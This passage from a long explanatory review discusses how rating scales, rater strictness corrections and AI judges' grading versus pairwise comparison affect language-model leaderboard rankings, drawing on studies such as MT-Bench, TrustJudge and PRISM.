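Rounding adds less than one grade to any answer, so it can reverse the order only if the models are less than one grade apart. Leaderboard gaps are often much smaller, such as the 0.04 between GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 on MT-Bench. But the bias is large only when answers cluster just above or just below a cutoff. If each model's answers are spread over several grades, rounding adds about half a grade to both models' averages, and the gap between them stays mostly the same. Kaiser and Lepinteur found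 nearly identical regression results when people rated their life satisfaction on a continuous scale and on one with separate grades.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, to reduce rounding. Finer scales don't always help when the rater is an AI model. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compares AI ratings of texts with human labels. AI ratings on three-grade scales agreed least with the human labels for sentiment, but for political leaning, an accuracy score called macro-F1 fell from 0.58 with three grades to 0.48 with 21.

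Combining ratings from several people raises a different problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater might score only between 0 and 10 and another only between 90 and 100. Each set may be a correct interval scale for that person, but averaging the two requires a common zero and unit.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proved in 2003 that shared endpoints are enough for this. All raters must agree on which outcomes are best and worst and give those outcomes the same two numbers, which fixes both the zero and the unit of their scales.

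Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think translation tasks can come close to this condition, because an evaluator can show every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. A story or a chat has no single best answer, so raters may disagree about the endpoints. Even if they agree, one person may care much more than another about getting the best answer instead of the worst. An evaluator who gives both people the same endpoints is choosing to count them equally, and this choice replaces the interpersonal comparability that some voting theorems require.

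### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people to compare whole systems, a method they call system-level probabilistic assessment. Each person reads several outputs from two systems and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the first is better. An average estimate above 50% favours the first system.

They tested this in 2022 on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest. Ninety crowd workers each read 25 stories, one by each model and one by a person for each of five prompts, without knowing which writers were human. The workers estimated the chances for five pairs of writers, then rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5.

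Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had no independent measure of story quality. They assumed that larger models write better, citing earlier research on GPT-3. They also expected people to prefer human stories to Ada's. They expected no preference between human stories and Davinci's, because an earlier study had found that people could not tell Davinci's text from human text.

| Comparison | Expected result | Average chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
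|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | +0.32, not significant |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | +0.24, not significant |
| Ada and human | Ada worse | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4%, not significant | −0.39 |

Ratings recovered two of the five expected results, and the system-level question recovered all five. The average ratings did put the four model sizes in the expected order, but they missed two of those comparisons because the differences were not statistically significant. The only unexpected preference was for Davinci over human writers. That result is not necessarily wrong, because people who can't tell two kinds of text apart may still like one more.

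The two methods also used different amounts of evidence. People's estimates drew on five stories per writer, while each rating covered only one. A single story is a noisier guide to a writer, which could by itself explain why fewer results were significant.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their tests had a statistical power of almost 1, so they would almost always detect differences of the observed size. That is hard to reconcile with two such differences not reaching significance. In a fairer test, each person would have rated all 25 stories.

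Comparing whole systems lets people decide how much a terrible story should count, which averages and votes on single answers don't allow. But as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, this method doesn't measure how much better one system is than another. For example, a person who is certain that one system is better should answer 100%, even if the difference is slight.

People also have habits when they estimate percentages. In a second experiment, on images, the researchers excluded people whose estimates for "X is better" and "Y is better" added up to more than 110%. This and their other checks left 29 of 60 participants.

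### Strict, lenient and cautious raters

Raters can use the same scale differently in three common ways. A **shift** moves all of a rater's grades up or down, as when a strict rater gives every answer two points less than a colleague. A **stretch** makes the gaps between a rater's grades wider or narrower. **Avoidance of extremes** keeps grades near the middle, so an excellent answer and a good one might both get a 7. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) calls a downward shift "severity" and avoidance of extremes "centrality".

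A shift can reverse a ranking even if every rater prefers the same model. Suppose every rater puts A one point above B. Strict raters give A a 5 and B a 4, and lenient raters give them 9 and 8. If strict raters happen to produce 80% of A's ratings but only 20% of B's, the averages are

$$\bar{x}_A=0.8\times5+0.2\times9=5.8,\qquad \bar{x}_B=0.2\times4+0.8\times8=7.2.$$

B leads by 1.4 points, although every rater would vote for A. Strict raters score 4 points lower than lenient ones, and their share of A's ratings is 60 percentage points higher than their share of B's. This lowers A's average by 2.4 points relative to B's, which outweighs A's true lead of 1 point. Any imbalance above 25 percentage points would reverse the order here.

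More ratings would not help if the imbalance stayed the same, because extra data narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate but leaves the bias in place. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) make this point about leaderboards in general.

Even trained raters often differ in strictness. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) collected judgments of machine translations from professionals who each assessed the same number of passages from every system. Their average scores still varied by up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German, and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

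Written definitions don't remove the differences either. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, studied a student paper competition with 58 papers and 63 judges, each of whom read only three to five papers. The instructions defined the scores, so that a 7, for example, meant a paper just reached the standard for publication. One paper got 9 and 4.5 for its overall contribution from two judges who both ranked it first among the papers they had read. Either the judges differed in strictness or one had read a much weaker set, and the two scores alone cannot show which.

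Stretch, by contrast, can put the average at odds with the majority. Suppose two raters each give A a 6 and B a 5, while a third gives A a 3 and B a 7. B has the higher average, 5.67 to 5, although two of the three prefer A. The third rater may just use more of the scale, in which case a one-point gap from the others may mean as much as a four-point gap from this rater. Or the third rater may feel more strongly. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so any correction for stretch may also remove real differences in how strongly people feel.

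### What each correction removes

The table applies five corrections to the strict and lenient raters, assuming that both groups produce the same number of ratings.

| Correction | A's lead | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 points | Nothing | Shift, stretch and uneven grades |
| Balanced assignment | 1 point | Shift | Stretch and uneven grades |
| Centring within each rater | 0.64 points | Shift, if raters see similar answers | Stretch and uneven grades |
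| Z-scores within each rater | 1.6 standard deviations | Shift and stretch, if raters see similar answers | Uneven grades |
| Rater-effect model | 1 point in the simplest version | Shift, and in some versions personal use of the grades | Whatever the model omits |
| Anchoring vignettes | A quarter of the distance between two anchors | Shift and stretch, if raters agree on the anchors | Uneven grades between the anchors |

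Balanced assignment gives each rater the same number of answers from every model. Strict raters then lower every model's average by the same amount. In the example, A would average 7 and B would average 6.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 professional ratings of translated passages to test ways of assigning raters. Three people had rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing which ratings to keep. They measured how often all the significant differences in one simulated study had the same direction in a repeat.

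Having the same rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled this stability for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment. Only balancing how many translations each rater scored from each system also helped, but generally less, perhaps because a rater may be especially strict about one kind of text. For a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

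Centring subtracts each rater's average from that rater's grades. Researchers can apply it after an unbalanced study, but it treats every difference between raters' averages as a difference in strictness. In the example, strict raters see mostly A's answers, which are better, so their average is higher than it would be with a balanced set. Subtracting that average removes some of A's lead, leaving A only 0.64 points ahead.

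Centring can even create an error. Suppose two raters are equally strict. One gives A an 8 and an outstanding third model a 10, and the other gives B a 6 and a terrible fourth model a 2. After centring, A has −1 and B has +2, so B moves ahead only because it was rated alongside a worse model. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) found that very good or very bad competitors can also affect rankings in simulations based on real data from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

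A z-score also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's grades, so that every rater's scores have the same average and spread. In 2013 Graham, Baldwin and colleagues applied this method to crowd workers' ratings of translations on a continuous scale. Standardising the scores increased agreement between workers by up to 0.144 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Riley and colleagues found that z-scores made rankings more stable. The gain was mostly modest when one rater judged all the systems on each document, and larger in unbalanced studies. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that z-scores may not make raters comparable, because the scores may not follow a normal distribution. Even if they did, equal spreads would not mean that people care equally.

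Z-scores also ignore which prompt each answer belongs to. In an evaluation for *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, raters graded five answers to each question from 1 to 5. The paper z-scores each rater's grades and notes that z-scores do not directly measure how a rater ranks the answers to any one question.

### When z-scores become votes

If a rater grades only one answer from each of two models, the z-scores contain no more information than a vote. Let the grades be $x_A$ and $x_B$, with $x_A$ higher. Their average is halfway between them, and each lies half the gap away from it. The standard deviation is also half the gap, so

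$$z_A=\frac{(x_A-x_B)/2}{(x_A-x_B)/2}=+1,\qquad z_B=-1.$$

One rater's grades of 10 and 1 have the same z-scores as another's grades of 8 and 7. Equal grades have a standard deviation of zero, so the analyst has to set both z-scores to 0, which amounts to a tie.

Z-scoring each rater's grades separately can change the winner. Suppose ten raters each grade one answer from A and one from B, and their grades match those in the ten-prompt example. B leads by half a point on the original grades. After z-scoring, A averages +0.4 and B averages −0.4, so A wins, as it does in the vote. If a single rater had given all 20 grades, z-scoring would have applied the same formula to all of them, and B would still lead.

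With three models, z-scores keep some information about the gaps between grades. They distinguish grades of 9, 8 and 1, where the middle model is close to the best, from grades of 9, 2 and 1, where it is close to the worst. They don't show whether the rater's grades spanned one point or nine. A model's z-score also depends on which other models the rater graded, so adding a model can change the order of two others.

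### Rater-effect models and shared anchors

A rater-effect model estimates answer quality and raters' habits together. The simplest version treats each grade as the chatbot's quality plus the rater's leniency. In the example, it recovers A's lead of exactly one point because strict and lenient raters each graded both chatbots.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a more flexible version, the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. It predicts the odds that a rater gives grade $k$ instead of the grade below:

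$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade }k)}{P(\text{grade }k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$, and $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ measures how reluctant that rater is to move from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. A rater who avoids the top grade has a high threshold there. Thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the model can account for uneven gaps between grades as well as strict raters.

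The model needs some overlap in the answers that raters grade. If one group grades only A and another grades only B, a low average for A could be due to strict raters or bad answers, and no calculation can separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings per answer and giving raters some answers in common.

They tried the method on an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a simple program that copied the first three sentences. On the original averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and the human writers. One of these two models had been scored by unusually severe raters, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale.

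This shows that rater effects could change which model comes first, but the new order is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their study a proof of concept, fitted each source separately because a single fit covering all the sources did not work. Separate fits may not share a zero point, so quality scores from different fits are hard to compare.

Katoch and colleagues fit ratings and votes together, treating both as imperfect evidence of one hidden ability per model. That makes sense if the two kinds of judgment differ only because of noise and bias. But in a reversal like the ten-prompt example, votes and averages disagree because they summarise the same grades differently. One ability score per model can't match both orders, so the weight the analyst gives to each kind of data can decide which model comes first.

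Anchoring vignettes are a more direct way to measure habits. Every rater grades the same few sample answers, and the analyst uses those grades to adjust the rest. Suppose a strict rater gives a poor sample a 2 and a good one a 6, while a lenient rater gives them 6 and 10. The analyst can place every other grade by its distance from the poor sample, as a share of the distance between the two:

$$\frac{x-x_{\text{poor}}}{x_{\text{good}}-x_{\text{poor}}}.$$

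A then gets 0.75 from both raters and B gets 0.5, no matter which rater graded more of A's answers. This method applies Boutilier's idea but uses two samples in place of the best and worst possible outcomes. It works only if raters agree on how good the samples are and judge them by the same standard as everything else.

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used a similar method to compare groups of evaluators working in different languages. All the groups scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a machine translation and a reference translation. Each group's scores on this shared set and on human translations gave two fixed points, which determined how to shift and stretch that group's scores. The evaluators compared English with English in the shared set but two different languages in the main task, so the method assumes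 that they were equally strict in both.

### Using a single AI judge

Using a single AI judge removes differences between raters. GPT-4 grades every model on MT-Bench, so if it is equally strict with all of them, its strictness cannot change their order, though uneven spacing between its grades still can. Scores from different judges are harder to combine. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to nine AI models' ratings of hate speech and found that the AI models differed systematically from human raters in both severity and use of the scale.

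A single judge's grades can also depend on details of its instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined AI judges that used a rubric to grade answers on MT-Bench and two other datasets. Reordering the rubric changed the top answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. Centring cannot correct this, because the change in grade varies from answer to answer.

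## Do AI judges rank models differently when they grade and when they compare?

The June 2023 LMSYS leaderboard ranked GPT-3.5-turbo above both Claude-v1 and Claude-instant-v1 on MT-Bench but below both on Arena.

| Model | MT-Bench score | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 1130 |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 | 1178 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 7.85 | 1156 |

This is weak evidence about the two formats, because the judges and prompts also differed and the grades were nearly equal. GPT-3.5-turbo led Claude-v1 by an average of 0.04 points, or about six points in total over 160 answers.

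The choice of prompts alone could explain why Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo swapped places. On the opening questions, GPT-4 gave Claude-v1 a higher average score than GPT-3.5-turbo (8.15 to 8.08), which matches Arena's order. GPT-3.5-turbo moved ahead overall only because of the follow-up questions, where it averaged 7.81 to Claude-v1's 7.65.

The two scores ranked the rest of the leaderboard mostly the same way. Twenty models had both scores, which makes 190 pairs, and the scores ranked 13 of those pairs in opposite orders. In seven of the 13, the MT-Bench scores were less than 0.1 apart.

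### What a clean test holds fixed

A clean test of the format keeps the judge, prompts, answers and criteria the same and changes only whether the judge sees one answer or two at a time.

Even then, a ranking by average grade can differ from a ranking by votes for two reasons. The judge may react differently to two answers than to one, and an average summarises judgments differently from a count of wins. An evaluator can separate these effects by also converting the grades into votes. The converted votes come from the same judgments as the average grades, so any difference between those two rankings is due to the arithmetic described earlier. Any difference between the rankings from converted and direct votes comes from how the judge behaves, because both use the same arithmetic.

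A test can also measure whether grades and comparisons disagree about individual answers or about how models rank. A judge might grade one answer higher but pick the other when comparing the two. If these reversals favor each model equally often, the judge's grades and picks can conflict on many prompts and still produce the same ranking of models.

### GPT-4's grades and choices on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. GPT-4 graded six models' MT-Bench answers and also compared them in pairs, and the researchers converted the grades into votes. On first-turn questions where both formats produced a winner, it was the same model 97% of the time. Agreement fell to 70% when ties were included.

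These two percentages and their vote counts are enough to work out roughly what happened in every case. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on follow-up questions and on a sample of Arena prompts, and got similar results.

| Outcome | First turn | Second turn | Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| Tie in both formats | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 28% | 27% | 25% |
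| Opposite winners | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Number of cases | 1,138 | 1,161 | 2,968 |

GPT-4 rarely picked opposite winners when grading and when comparing. Nearly all the disagreement came from cases in which one format produced a winner and the other a tie. A tie in grading meant equal grades, while a tie in comparison meant that GPT-4 either declared one or changed its choice when the order of the answers changed.

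Most of the models in this test were far apart in quality, and only GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were close. A judge can stay consistent more easily when one answer is clearly better.

### Lower-scored answers that win comparisons

Conflicts look much more common in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted on 28% of the pairs. Among Meta's open models, the rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

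Wang and colleagues describe the problem as lower-scored answers beating higher-scored ones, but their conflict rate covers three situations:

- the answer with the higher score loses the comparison
- the answer with the higher score only ties
- two answers with equal scores do not tie

Only a strict reversal, where the scores and the comparison pick opposite winners, is a contradiction about which answer is better. GPT-4's 30% disagreement rate on MT-Bench is based on nearly the same definition, and opposite winners made up only two of those percentage points. The 28% for GPT-4o is not a rate of strict reversals either, though the split may be different in the newer data. Wang and colleagues also balanced their data so that every score appeared equally often, and the rate might differ on an ordinary leaderboard.

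A five-point scale forces many unequal answers into the same grade. To recover the lost detail, Wang and colleagues use the probabilities that the judge model assigns to each possible score. In one of their examples, a judge gives a travel post a 62% chance of scoring 3 and a 38% chance of scoring 4. Recording the likelier score gives 3, but the probability-weighted average is

$$0.62\times3+0.38\times4=3.38.$$

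Their full method takes this average on a 100-point scale and converts it back to five points. It lowered the conflict rate from 23% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. Rounding therefore caused some of the conflict, but most of it remained.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily make its grades agree with its comparisons. The two conflicted on 59% of the pairs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, compared with 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

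### What a tied score hides

When two answers get the same score but one wins the comparison, the judge may have detected a real difference that its scores were too coarse to show, or it may have picked a winner more or less at random.

Landesberg (2026) tested this with GPT-5 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The model scored answers to Arena prompts from 0 to 100, then compared them in 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed.

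| Result on the same pairs | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it found a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct overall, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it almost always picked one, and its choice agreed with the reference scores 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66% for the smallest gaps in reference score to 94% for the largest, which shows that GPT-5 could detect real differences that its tied scores had hidden. The reference scores came with the data and are themselves an imperfect measure of quality.

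A longer scale did not prevent ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. When Landesberg rounded the scores to 20 levels, the share of ties hardly changed.

The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which made the overall figures look better. The benefit of comparing also did not carry over to every task. When GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had to choose the best of four answers within a fixed budget, comparing every pair worked less well than scoring.

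In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) is more sceptical of the winners that comparisons produce. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly picked winners when comparing. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices on a question went against its own majority, and on the worst question 56% did.

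Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate differences that barely exist. The statistical test behind this conclusion asked whether one set of 29 answers scored higher than the other overall. It found no significant difference, but that doesn't mean the two answers to each question were equally good, since one set could win some questions and lose others. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so a gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about

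$$0.6\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}=0.12.$$

A gap of 0.36 is three times as large, so the scores probably did separate some of the pairs. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to score one of them higher.

The two studies are compatible. A judge that is right about 80% of the time provides useful information, but any single choice may be wrong. In Yagubyan's data, 11 repeated comparisons were needed for the majority to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. But repetition cannot remove a consistent bias, such as GPT-4o-mini's preference for the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions.

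### Features that fool a comparison

A judge that is sensitive to small differences in quality may also be sensitive to small differences unrelated to quality, such as length. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers containing a numbered list by adding a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.

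Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how "distractor features" affect both formats. Adding features that the judge favored flipped about 35% of its pairwise choices but only 9% of its absolute scores. They conclude that absolute scores reflect answer quality better than pairwise choices do when a model can exploit the judge's biases.

Ratings may be harder to manipulate partly because they are coarse, which also makes them miss real differences. If a distractor makes an answer look slightly better to the judge, the answer may still get a 7, but the same small difference can decide a close comparison. This would help explain why Landesberg found comparisons more accurate while Tripathi and colleagues found them easier to manipulate. Ordinary pairs of answers mostly test a judge's ability to detect quality rather than its ability to ignore distractors.

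### Why inconsistent judges can still rank consistently

The percentages so far are for individual answers. A leaderboard combines hundreds of judgments, and many of the disagreements cancel out, so a 28% conflict rate does not mean that 28% of model pairs would change places.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley–Terry model to explain which inconsistencies affect a ranking. If two items differ in strength by $\Delta$, the log-probabilities of the two possible results differ by

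$$\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}=\Delta.$$

Reversing one vote therefore changes how well the fitted strengths explain the data by an amount equal to the gap between the two models' strengths. On Arena's scale, a reversed vote between models 400 points apart counts 40 times as much as one between models 10 points apart. Judges are most inconsistent on close pairs, where a reversed vote matters least.

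In one test, six AI models compared school texts and student essays that humans had already ranked. Each model saw every pair in both orders. On the school texts, Google's small Gemma-3-4B made the same choice in both orders for only 22% of pairs, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. But their rankings matched the human one almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was consistent on only 9% of the quarter of pairs that were closest together, but on 46% of the quarter that were furthest apart, which was enough to recover much of the order.

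Across both sets of texts, judges that were more consistent on distant pairs also tended to rank more accurately (correlation 0.90). Consistency on close pairs had a correlation of only 0.25 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

This makes random disagreement between formats less worrying for leaderboards, unless the top models are close. With systematic disagreement, each new vote pushes the ranking in the same direction, as when one model always writes longer answers and the judge prefers length when comparing. Only a test that ranks models can show how much of the disagreement remains in the rankings, and two of the studies ran such a test with one judge using both formats.

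### Eighteen models ranked in both formats

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 12 AI judges to rank the same 18 models. The judges graded each answer from 0 to 9 and separately compared answers in pairs, choosing a winner each time. As in *TrustJudge*, each grade was a probability-weighted average, so it could be fractional. Gao and colleagues then measured how closely each ranking matched Arena's ranking from July 2024.

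The table gives Spearman correlations for seven of the judges on the Arena-Hard prompts. A correlation of 1 means a ranking has the same order as Arena's, and 0 means there is no relationship. All three vote columns use Bradley–Terry scores.

| Judge | Average grade | Grades converted to votes | Direct votes | Five-option votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
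| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The format made little difference for the two strongest judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Grading did slightly better on these prompts, but comparing did slightly better on AlpacaEval, an older set of 805 prompts. GPT-4-turbo's correlation on AlpacaEval was 0.85 using average grades and 0.91 using direct votes.

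Weaker judges usually did better when comparing than when grading, sometimes by a wide margin. But GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen-2.5-72B did better when grading on both sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, Qwen's correlation was 0.86 with average grades and 0.46 with direct votes. The pattern is therefore not a reliable way to choose a format for a particular judge.

Gao and colleagues found that many of the smaller open models used as judges gave nearly the same grade to every answer, so the average grades barely separated the models being ranked. Converting the grades into votes can help because it preserves tiny differences between answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's correlation from 0.56 to 0.88, close to the 0.90 from direct votes, so the problem lay mainly in the averaging. On Arena-Hard, the conversion raised it only from 0.69 to 0.72, while direct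 votes reached 0.93, so there the judge itself did better when it saw both answers.

Gao and colleagues compared each ranking with Arena's, not with the ranking from the other format. Two rankings could match Arena equally well and still disagree with each other. But their results also include Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, which gives the number of misordered pairs when there are no ties:

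$$\text{misordered pairs}=\frac{1-\tau}{2}\times\text{all pairs}.$$

On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o had a tau of 0.869 with average grades and 0.804 with direct votes, so of the 153 pairs that 18 models make, it misordered 10 when grading and 15 when comparing. Its two rankings must disagree on at least five pairs and could disagree on as many as 25. Llama-3.1-70B misordered 40 pairs when grading and 14 when comparing, so its two rankings must disagree on at least 26.

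These are reversals between models, with the same judge and the same answers. Some may be due to chance, because another sample of prompts could also swap models that are close together. Some may also come from switching from averages to votes, rather than from the judge's behaviour. GPT-4o's converted votes also misordered 15 pairs, so this switch reversed at least five pairs while the grades stayed the same.

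Arena's ranking also comes from votes, so using it as the reference may favour the pairwise format. Even so, direct votes did not match Arena's ranking more closely than grades did for GPT-4o or GPT-4-turbo on Arena-Hard.

### Five-option votes, close models and cost

For the last column of the table, the judge could also rate the size of the difference, choosing from much better, better, equal, worse and much worse. An ordinary win counted as two votes, a large win as six, and a tie as one vote for each model.

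This extra information usually made the ranking worse. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's correlation with Arena fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.90 to 0.50. Gao and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggled with the more complicated instructions. Qwen-2.5-72B was again an exception on Arena-Hard, where its correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.92. The weights of two and six may also poorly match what the judges meant by their answers, and Gao and colleagues didn't test others.

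AI judges had trouble ranking closely matched models in both formats. Gao and colleagues gradually limited the test to pairs with smaller gaps on Arena, leaving out those whose confidence intervals overlapped. Agreement with Arena fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and format. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, tau dropped by about 0.25 when the models were no more than about 40 points apart, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by about 12.5 percentage points. At a gap of 40 points, the better model is expected to win 56% of the votes. A high correlation across all 18 models is therefore little help in deciding which of the top two should come first.

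Comparing every pair also takes far more judgments than grading, as it does on MT-Bench. When Gao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of judgments, strong judges did slightly better with grades, but several weaker ones still did better with comparisons. Using many prompts with few comparisons each also worked better than using few prompts with many comparisons each.

A judge needs fewer comparisons if it compares every model with a single reference model instead of comparing every pair. When GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard this way, with an early version of GPT-4 as the reference, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.95 with Arena's, almost the same as when it compared every pair.

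### Rankings checked against correct answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, covering subjects such as school maths and graduate-level science. An AI judge that couldn't see the correct answers either marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, or chose which of two responses was more likely to be correct. They compared the ranking from each method with the models' actual accuracy rather than with human votes.

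Right-or-wrong questions remove one cause of reversals. Every answer scores either 0 or 1, so all wins are by the same margin, and an error-free judge would rank the models in the same order by average score as by votes. The experiment therefore tests how well a judge works in each format, without having to weigh large differences against small ones.

On average, the formats were about equally accurate. The table shows the share of model pairs that each judge put in the wrong order, calculated from the average tau across the five benchmarks. All three judges are OpenAI models, and o3 is a reasoning model.

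| Judge | Direct marking | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 9% |
| o3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The difference was much larger when a weak judge faced hard questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of the questions correctly. It put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order when it graded responses directly, and 20% when it compared them. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so grading got 21 wrong and comparing got 11 wrong, which means the two formats ordered at least ten pairs differently. Comparing also worked better in three of the four cases with a weak judge. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, whose grading errors happened to correlate with the models' accuracy.

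A judge can rank models by their knowledge of facts it doesn't know itself. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not have decided the choice. Even when Remeli and Hardt used only these comparisons, the more accurate models tended to win. Gpt-oss-20b's average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, meaning the share of misordered model pairs rose from 10% to 16%.

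Weaker models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, which explains part of the difference. To test whether this affected the judge, Remeli and Hardt added repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs. o3's chance of choosing the first answer fell from 65% to 29% when that answer had the added repetition, and rose to 81% when the second answer had it. The effect disappeared when exactly one answer was correct.

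Correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. This is compatible with the findings of Tripathi and colleagues, who studied answers with features that exploit the judge's preferences. In Remeli and Hardt's data, repetition was more common in less accurate models, so a judge that penalised it often favoured the better model. A developer could remove the repetition without making the answers more accurate, and repetition would then no longer help the judge pick the more accurate model. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained specifically to win comparisons.

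## Do people rank models differently when they rate and when they vote?

People remember their ratings, so someone who votes on two answers soon after rating them may just repeat the order of the ratings. Most human studies avoid this by converting ratings into votes or by giving the two formats to different people. An AI judge, by contrast, can grade an answer and later compare it with another without remembering the grade.

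### Slider ratings from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 and collected 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models. A participant typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see.

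Participants in PRISM rated answers and did not vote. Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings of four answers to one prompt into six pairwise results, or "battles". Any difference between the average ratings and the battle results therefore comes from the arithmetic. Participants also saw the four answers together, so they could compare them while rating, which an MT-Bench judge cannot do.

A model won a battle only if its score was more than 5 points higher than its opponent's, and smaller gaps counted as ties. To choose this margin, Kirk and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which two or more models had given one person identical answers. The person's scores for these answers differed by 5.8 points on average, but the median difference was only 1.

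A tie margin, which counts small rating differences as ties, can bring the vote result closer to the average ratings. Suppose A leads B by 4 points on seven prompts and trails by 16 on three. B's average is 2 points higher, but A wins the vote 7 to 3. With a 5-point margin, A's seven wins become ties and B wins 3 to 0.

### Ranking by a random walk

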